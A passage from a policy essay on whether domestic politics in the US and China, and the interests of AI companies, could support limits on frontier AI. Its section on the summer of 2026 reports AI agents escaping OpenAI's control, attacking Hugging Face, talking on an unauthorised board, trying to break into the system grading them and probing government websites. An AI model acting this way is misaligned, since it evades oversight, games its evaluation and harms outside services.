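The Moscow Treaty took five months to negotiate and had no inspection system of its own. Senator John Kerry called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but joined a unanimous vote for it. New START resembled it in many ways and had better inspections, yet Obama had to bargain for months to get it ratified. He courted the Republican senator Jon Kyl, who eventually refused his support, and then won over another Republican, Bob Corker. Republican gains in the November 2010 elections raised the price of ratification by $4.1 billion. An election in the middle of a negotiation can change the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, and the November 2026 elections could do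 so for an AI agreement.

SALT II is harder to interpret because Carter gave up on ratification after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Hawks distrusted Carter, who had cancelled a bomber and spoken of eliminating nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat respected on military matters, offered to support the treaty if Carter raised defence spending by 4 to 5 per cent. Carter had proposed 3 per cent and eventually conceded about 4, two weeks before the invasion. Kreps and colleagues think he had come close to getting the treaty ratified.

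Two pairs of treaties can show that the explanation is plausible, but not that hawkishness caused the difference. Nixon signed during a thaw in relations with the Soviet Union, while Carter's treaty was before the Senate as relations collapsed. There is also a simpler explanation. Most Democratic senators vote for arms control whoever is president, so a Republican president can usually count on them and needs only some of his own party. A Democratic president has to get the remaining votes from Republicans, who have both political and military reasons to refuse. This would produce the same pattern even if senators learned nothing from a president's signature.

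Some senators did give the reason the model predicts. Jeff Sessions, a Republican, argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively. But a senator who opposed New START for partisan reasons might have made the same argument. The record also omits any treaty a president never signed because the Senate seemed certain to reject it.

*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models leaders who negotiate with the next election in mind. In the model, hawks can more credibly threaten to walk away than doves can, which helps them renegotiate after an election. But if voters choose candidates based on expected future performance, this advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both sides.

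If the ratification premium exists, it also affects what a limit achieves. A president who wins votes for an AI treaty by promising more money for military AI outside its terms may reduce the danger less than the treaty alone would. The rival might also see the new spending as a threat and refuse to sign. Kreps and colleagues note that the Soviet Union and later Russia did not seem to object to the military spending that Carter and Obama promised, but their model doesn't include a response from the foreign government.

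They expect growing partisanship to raise the premium for Democratic presidents and encourage them to use executive agreements, which don't require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Executive agreements may be less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons. A president can order the armed forces to dismantle missiles, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before the government could enforce a cap on private companies' training runs.

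## What has domestic pressure done to the American and Chinese positions on AI?

In September 2026, President Trump was unlikely to sign such a law. That month he phoned Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Over a speakerphone, Trump said that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 8 November, five days after Republicans lost both houses of Congress, CBS broadcast an interview in which he said, "I don't mind guardrails."

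Voters may not have changed his mind. His administration had started to restrict AI companies before the election, and eleven days after the broadcast he told a summit in China that the United States would not allow global rules on AI.

### What Trump said and what his administration did

By September the administration had already restricted AI more than Trump's speeches suggested, forcing Anthropic to suspend two models and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls the result a "secret, de facto licensing system" and argues that events had forced an administration opposed to regulation to change course. The think tank is close to the Democrats and wanted talks with China on slowing AI down, so it had a reason to look for signs of a shift, but the administration did impose these restrictions,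 whatever its motive.

On 8 September Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who handled the AI talks with China, ruled out a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". Unlike Trump's objection that the danger is a hoax, this one would no longer apply if China agreed to pause too, though Bessent may have been confident that it never would.

Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The day after the White House announced it, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

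His tone was softer in the November interview. Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns* reports that he thought the risk from AI was "not nearly as real as they talk" and could be managed. Asked whether he would work with Democrats on AI safety legislation, he answered "Absolutely", provided the rules did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He also said his government had once told an AI executive, whom he did not name, to get ready for jail. If the story is true, Trump does not object to government control of AI companies when he is the one exercising it.

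On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he said that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

The interview and the speech don't strictly contradict each other, because Trump could sign an American safety law and still refuse to let an international body regulate American companies. He might even accept a limit agreed directly with China, since a rule that slowed both countries equally would not put the United States second. Nobody outside the White House knows how far he would go. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that he previously preferred to let companies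 police themselves.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Washington in the last week of September. Their governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the fact sheet, the next exchange is to take place by November.

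Before the summit, American officials had floated asking companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Bessent also suggested protocols for later talks, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), covering AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

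*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that the agreement left open which incidents a government must report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson favored separating accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and quickly telling both presidents about any incident involving nuclear command systems. Accidents are politically easier to report, because a government that reports its own attack is admitting to a hostile act.

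The White House said both countries had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Since the two governments describe the dialogue differently, they may also take a while to agree on what counts as an incident.

### Human control, by Bessent's account

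The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is even less definite, because it rests on a television interview Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from that interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

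These are different limits. A general who approves an attack and then lets an AI system choose each target has met the second condition, because a person launched the operation, but not the first.

No written statement from the talks includes either version, as VOA reported the following week. The nearest Chinese wording is in a report by Xinhua, the state news agency. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This wording also covers civilian AI and doesn't mention military decisions.

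Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, approves of the idea but wants the governments to specify which decisions people must make. He says the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an enemy. Under wartime pressure, commanders in any army could start approving whatever the AI recommends, and they would then have little control over decisions even though they were involved in every one.

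Bessent presented the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements and said it had nothing to do with competition over AI. If he is right, the United States gave up very little by agreeing to it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the promise in writing.

### Why the Republicans lost

By 6 November, three days after the congressional elections, the Democrats had gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives and seven in the Senate, enough to control both from January, according to CBS News' *Trump talks to 60 Minutes' Ross Douthat in first sit-down interview*. More than two dozen House races and two Senate races were still undecided.

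Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. But the question measured opinions of AI, and most of these voters may have based their vote on something else.

In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, Trump blamed his party's defeat on the war with Iran, the price of petrol and a dislike of Israel, and said that he had not been on the ballot himself. His vice president, JD Vance, had written that "the reason we lost is the war". Neither man had much reason to blame AI, since both intended to keep their AI policy and would have had to admit that voters disliked it. But the exit polls suggest that other subjects did matter more. UDN's *政策轉彎！川普鬆口「願適度監管 AI 」 但有一前提…* reports that three-quarters of voters thought the economy was in bad shape, and that seven in ten of these voted for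 a Democrat for the House. This group made up just over half of all voters, so the Democrats could have won the national vote without gaining anyone who cared about AI.

This evidence is indirect. A poll in which voters named the issue that decided their vote would be better evidence, particularly if it separated AI from the cost of living, which many people connect with data centres.

### Electricity, jobs and superintelligence

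People who told NBC that AI would do harm may have had different harms in mind. Some oppose a data centre planned near their home because it would use so much electricity and water, some fear for their jobs, and others think a superintelligence could escape human control.

Local opposition to data centres has had the clearest results. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict them, while *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The counts differ, but both show strong opposition. In heavily Republican South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won the Senate race.

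A vote against a data centre is poor evidence of support for a treaty, though. Residents who object to the noise or the electricity bill get what they want if the company builds in another state and trains the same model there. Workers who fear for their jobs might prefer retraining or a tax on the companies to a cap on training, which would still let employers replace them with existing models. Only the fear of losing control of AI leads directly to the stricter limits on frontier systems.

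Some politicians do make that argument. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who easily won re-election in Georgia, said that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But a candidate who warns about data centres, layoffs and extinction in one speech can attract voters worried about any of the three, and the election result won't show which of those voters would support a deal with China.

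### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, campaigned over AI. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
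| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Stan cites a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, which covers only spending on House and Senate seats. The $63 million is Public First's own figure.

Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway, so its success rate of 85 per cent, compared with Public First's 59 per cent, doesn't show that its spending was more effective. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who are each 95 per cent likely to win without help, and eight who each have an even chance. It can expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money changes nothing.

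Its money may have mattered more in June, when it spent about $8 million in a Democratic House primary to oppose Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the industry's donors did not get an opponent of regulation in his place, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Their spending may still have frightened other politicians.

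The winners did not necessarily adopt the donors' views either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, wants federal safeguards on AI.

The Democrats still can't pass most bills without Republican votes, because it takes 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority block a vote. The Democrats held 47 seats before the election, so seven gains would give them 54, and winning both undecided races would give them 56. Even with 56, they would need at least four Republicans to pass most bills, and at least eleven to ratify a treaty or override a veto.

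Hearings and subpoenas need only a majority, so from January Democratic committee chairs can demand documents from AI companies and officials, including the unpublished rules the administration has been using to restrict new models. The election has therefore raised the chance of disclosure much sooner than the chance of a cap on training.

### Did the vote change Trump's language?

The administration restricted new models and agreed to the channel with China before anyone voted, so the result of the vote can't explain either decision. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents attacked outside services, better explain the September talks. They also gave Bessent a specific request to make of China.

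Politicians can react to an election before it happens, but Trump showed no public sign that he feared losing seats over AI. Concern about AI had grown throughout the year, yet he was still calling that concern a hoax six or seven weeks before the vote.

Trump offered to work with Democrats on AI in an interview recorded three days after they won Congress (CBS News, *Donald Trump, the 2026 post-midterm elections interview*, 2026). The election result probably explains the offer, because he needs their votes for budgets and much else. But AI does not seem to have been his priority. When asked to name one thing he would like to do with a Democratic majority, he chose immigration, and he agreed to AI legislation only when the interviewer, Ross Douthat, raised it. His answer, "I don't mind," does not commit him to anything. Support for an actual bill would be much stronger evidence that his position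 has changed.

The election also gave Trump a reason not to regulate AI. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, its largest one-day fall since April 2025. Vesti's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите* (2026) reports that investors feared stricter rules would slow the industry and data-centre construction. Trump, who counts the stock market among his successes, blamed the Democrats.

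Domestic pressure can also push a president towards a deal with China on something other than AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to buy more from American farmers. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and could help Trump in farming states after the Republican losses. Soybean sales would benefit farming voters within months, whereas an AI limit would immediately cost some companies money, and nobody would see the disaster it prevented.

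Chinese observers also saw little change. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the midterms had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. State media had an interest in presenting the relationship as stable, but Trump's APEC speech the same day gives little reason to doubt Wu's assessment, at least on AI.

### What China asks for

Xi's public position has changed less than Trump's. In November 2025 he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that would set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). The United States was already rejecting attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. When the organisation opened in 2026, Xi said governments should take AI's risks seriously and keep AI "always under human control",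 a phrase Xinhua repeated after Shenzhen.

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions for discussing AI with the United States. Many analysts took them to be the government's own. The first was that the two sides must distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States must show that any rules would bind its own companies, for example by subjecting them to outside audits.

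The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met the second condition, because several states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028. China may not be satisfied by audits that only one state will require and that are more than a year away. The first condition is harder to meet because China regards the chip controls as an attempt to hold it back, while American officials defend them as a security measure.

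After the September summit, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Trump rejects that kind of global body, so both governments support talks but disagree about who should write the rules.

These Chinese statements neither offer to slow AI development nor rule it out. The flat claim that China would refuse a pause comes from Bessent, who used it to explain why the United States couldn't pause either. China's heavy spending to catch up suggests reluctance, but negotiators don't yet know how it would respond to a specific proposal for both countries to slow down together, with inspections.

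The phrase "human control" is too broad to settle the question, because it can mean an emergency switch, a ban on autonomous weapons or close supervision by the state. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that China has many definitions of "loss of control". A government could sincerely support human control while believing its own companies already provide it.

### What Chinese leaders may want at home

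The best-documented motive for China's limits on AI is party control. China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. China has these rules even though Trump says it has "no guardrails" apart from what Xi decides. They mainly concern the content that AI systems show the public, so they are better evidence that the party fears dissent than that it fears superintelligence.

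The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system that caused nationwide chaos would also threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule. It thinks Chinese leaders probably worry more about a rushed American model than about their own companies, which they believe they can manage. That worry would explain why CCTV wanted American companies audited first, but the think tank infers it from what the party usually cares about and cites no official who has expressed it.

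Economic growth gives China a reason to resist limits on AI. In August 2025 its State Council published the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI devices and agents through more than 70 per cent of key sectors by 2027. The plan is firm evidence of what the government wants from AI, but a cap on training future models would not necessarily prevent wider use of existing ones. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their models for free, and the government has made this central to its strategy abroad. A limit on releasing dangerous models would hurt that strategy more directly than slower research would.

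The effect of youth unemployment on China's AI policy is harder to predict. Official figures put unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, at 18.9 per cent in August 2025. A government worried about unrest might slow the automation of office work, or it might promote AI in the hope of creating new industries that employ graduates.

The wish to catch up is probably the strongest reason for a country to refuse a freeze, since pausing would keep it behind. China has been building its own chip industry to avoid that. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, while they develop their own. He thinks they are "many years behind", although as an American official defending chip controls, he has a reason to think so. If Chinese leaders agreed with him, a freeze would look worse to them, unless they had given up hope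 of catching up.

China's warmth towards Trump in Shenzhen had a more immediate purpose. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*) that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. Promises to cooperate on AI are easy to make and may have helped China stay on good terms with Trump, so they are weak evidence of how seriously Xi takes the risk.

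China's laws and plans show what its leaders value, but not how they would choose when their aims conflict. An act that meant giving up something they value would reveal more than another speech, for instance if China stopped a company from releasing a powerful model because of the danger to other countries.

### What each government has conceded

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced by both governments** | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same |
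| **Reported by Bessent only** | Human involvement in military decisions | The same |
| **Offered at home** | Openness to unspecified guardrails | Existing rules on public AI services |
| **Not conceded** | A pause, global regulation or an end to chip controls | A pause, limits on downloadable models or a smaller role for the UN |

The United States has changed its public statements more than China has, mostly because it started by flatly denying the danger. China already favoured dialogue and human control at the start of the year, so it could agree to both without changing its position. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

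Neither government has yet made a concession that tested its political support at home. The dialogue and the military understanding needed no vote in Congress, and neither required a company to delay a model or give up chips. A working incident channel would be the first concession to burden companies, since they would have to report their accidents.

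## Why would an AI company accept rules that cost it money?

Companies that report accidents give up secrecy and may lose customers, yet some AI developers have asked for much heavier burdens. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for limits on how fast the whole industry improves its models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A company can have several reasons to ask for such rules, and most would apply even if it cared only about profit.

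### What a company can gain from a rule

A rule costs a company less if it also binds competitors. Suppose three extra months of testing would cost a developer $1 billion in delayed sales and another $4 billion because customers would switch to a rival that had not waited. If the law makes everyone wait, the developer loses only the first $1 billion. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) also quotes the company's view that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

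A company may also accept a mild limit to avoid a strict one. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). People who want a law must pay to organise and lobby for it, so a company can prevent a campaign by giving them part of what they want. Suppose a strict law would be worth 80 to an environmental group and cost a polluter 100, and a campaign would cost the group 30. If the polluter voluntarily makes cuts worth 55 to the group, the law would add only 25, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so the group won't campaign. If those cuts cost the polluter 40, it saves 60. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies reduced toxic emissions faster where more people belonged to conservation groups, which fits the model.

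A company may also accept a rule because it puts competitors at a disadvantage. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a rule that raises a company's costs can still increase its profits if it raises competitors' costs by more. Suppose a large developer makes $3 on each $10 subscription. A testing rule costs it $1 per subscription, but costs smaller rivals $3 because they spread the same tests over fewer customers. If the rivals' higher prices let the developer charge $11.50 without losing subscribers, it makes $3.50 per subscription. If it can charge only $10.50, it makes $2.50 and should oppose the rule.

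In the United States, companies may want a national law to override state laws (federal pre-emption). California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and a company might prefer one strict set of definitions and deadlines to three different ones. But pre-emption also appeals to companies that want no rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without a federal safety law to replace them. Amodei opposed the plan, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

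Fear of lawsuits and lost trust can also make a company want rules, because one company's accident can hurt the others. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants because they knew that a second accident anywhere could threaten them all. Joseph Rees's history of the institute is titled *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A legal standard makes careless competitors take more care and gives companies that meet it a better, though seldom complete, defence in court.

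Employees also put pressure on AI companies because they can leave for a competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and the story makes Anthropic look good, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers.

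Finally, the people who run a company may believe the danger is real and would see a catastrophe as a loss to themselves. The table lists what a company would probably do if each motive were its main one.

| Motive | Behaviour that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A rule that binds rivals too | It pays for ways to check compliance, and slows down once its rivals verifiably do |
| Forestalling a stricter law | It offers more when a strict law looks likely and less when the threat fades |
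| Raising rivals' costs | It favours rules that small companies can't afford, and opposes exemptions for them |
| One national rule | It supports a national law even if that law is as strict as the strictest state's |
| Protection from liability and loss of trust | It acts fastest after a public accident, and asks for legal protection in return |
| Pressure from employees | It changes course after staff protest or resign |
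| Belief in the danger | It accepts costs before it has to, including ones that weaken its position |

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A law often has some supporters who believe in it and others who profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named after two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

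The members of such an alliance who profit from a rule may care most about its details. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler describe how environmentalists and eastern American coal producers both supported a rule that made new power stations install equipment to remove sulphur. The rule applied even to stations that burned low-sulphur coal from the west, so they had less reason to avoid the dirtier eastern coal. If an AI company has a commercial interest in a rule, that doesn't prove its fears are false, but it is a reason to look closely at which companies the rule would burden.

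### DuPont changes sides

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, the chemicals later restricted by the Montreal Protocol. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont disputed the evidence, but promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a danger to health. It started looking for substitutes, then shelved most of that work around 1981, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In September 1986 DuPont and its trade association announced their support for international limits.

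Several of the motives fit this change. An environmental group's lawsuit had forced the US government to set a timetable for deciding on new rules. American producers did not want strict rules at home that their European competitors escaped, and a treaty would bind both. *There's Money in the Air* (1997), by James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, puts more weight on profit. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could make, and limits would push customers towards more expensive substitutes that DuPont was well placed to develop. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), doubts the popular version of this story, in which DuPont already had the substitutes ready. His doubts are supported by the fact that DuPont had shelved its research on substitutes for five years.

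New evidence better explains DuPont's later decision to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning well beyond Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although the Montreal Protocol then required only a 50 per cent cut by the end of the century. Fear of lawsuits might also explain why it acted so quickly. DuPont could afford to stop because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI.

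### Chemical companies invite the inspectors in

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and requires companies to declare certain chemicals and admit international inspectors. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, advised the negotiators for years, helped arrange trial inspections, and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

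The treaty took away little of the industry's business because companies sold almost nothing for use in weapons. They did sell ordinary chemicals that can also be turned into nerve agents or mustard gas, and after three years members had to stop trading some of these with non-members. The association estimated that staying out of the treaty could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. Supporting a ban also helped the industry's reputation, which had suffered after the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984. Because the companies had joined the talks early, they got rules that let them protect trade secrets during inspections.

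Drug companies were less welcoming when negotiators drafted inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention. Their American trade association resisted routine visits because inspectors might learn how a valuable microbe or process worked. Both industries could say they opposed the weapons, so the difference probably came from what each would lose by accepting inspections or by staying out.

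If AI companies had to report incidents and host resident inspectors, their obligations would be roughly like those of chemical companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A limit on the speed of research would restrict the product itself, so the history of CFCs is a better guide to how companies might respond to such a limit.

### The summer that frightened the industry

About 1,200 agents were involved in the escape of OpenAI's models in July, nearly all of them running an unreleased model. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and that agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to break into the system grading them. OpenAI paused some of its training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the escape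 the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites.

OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors, as a company that believed in the danger would. But a company worried about lawsuits would also have stopped after such a public accident. OpenAI paused again in September, which makes it less likely that it was acting only for appearances, but doesn't show whether it was motivated by the danger or by the risk of lawsuits.

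AI company employees also appealed to the US government in July. Their appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordination. The signatories may have turned to the government because they thought their own employers could not slow down alone.

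Amodei borrowed their phrase for his essay of 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to improve much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- each developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its work;
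- developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it;
- democratic governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry should pace development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any particular policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position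 is consistent, because a company can be careful with its own models and still oppose a common limit, particularly if it is trying to catch up.

Hiring outside evaluators is better evidence that an AI company wants mutual restraint than posting in support of it, because the company has to spend money and give up some secrecy. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which is evidence of this kind. The magazine disagrees because Anthropic is paying its own inspector. It also objects that METR, the research group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Rivals and regulators would have more reason to trust an evaluator that they had chosen and that Anthropic could not dismiss.

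OpenAI's position changed more. In March 2025 it asked the federal government for a voluntary partnership and relief from state AI laws, but 18 months later it wanted mandatory rules. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements", which suggests that OpenAI still wanted uniform rules. Either belief in the danger or fear of stricter laws would explain the change. OpenAI's reaction to a federal bill at least as demanding as New York's law would help show which mattered more.

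### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The simplest way for developers to bind their competitors would be a contract among themselves, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

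A safety defence might not help them even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that competing on price would endanger the public. The court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic when the risk is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product.

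The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, it runs little legal risk because there is no agreement, but it has no assurance that the others will stop. A formal pact gives the companies more assurance but much more legal risk. To prove that they had an agreement, a plaintiff would use the same firm commitments, inspections and penalties that would make the pause hold.

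As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would decide when to stop work. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but a case about hotel prices is a reason for some caution. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly given private data to the same pricing software and largely followed its recommendations. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts this with a 2025 ruling in which another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case in Las Vegas. A safety auditor would also collect private information from competitors and tell them what to do, though it would not set prices.

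Four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They argue that the chief executives' public replies amounted to an illegal pact that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and that the pact began to form with the employees' statement in July. They accept that each company may slow down by itself. A few approving posts are weak evidence of a pact, particularly when the companies had not agreed on what to slow down or by how much. But a company that loses such a case must pay three times the damages, so the companies' lawyers will worry about that well before a court decides.

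Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The two may have meant different things, because a joint speed limit raises many legal problems that evaluators and shared warnings mostly do not.

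Competition officials mostly took Altman's side. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. He mentioned 2014 guidance that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needed no exemption. Neither view offers much protection for a joint slowdown, which would require companies to coordinate research and release dates as well as exchange warnings. Federal guidance also would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

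A law requiring every developer to slow down would largely remove the antitrust risk of slowing down together, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A developer that sincerely wants mutual restraint therefore has a reason to ask Congress for regulation, though one that wants to burden its rivals would ask for the same thing.

### Do the leaders want to lock in their lead?

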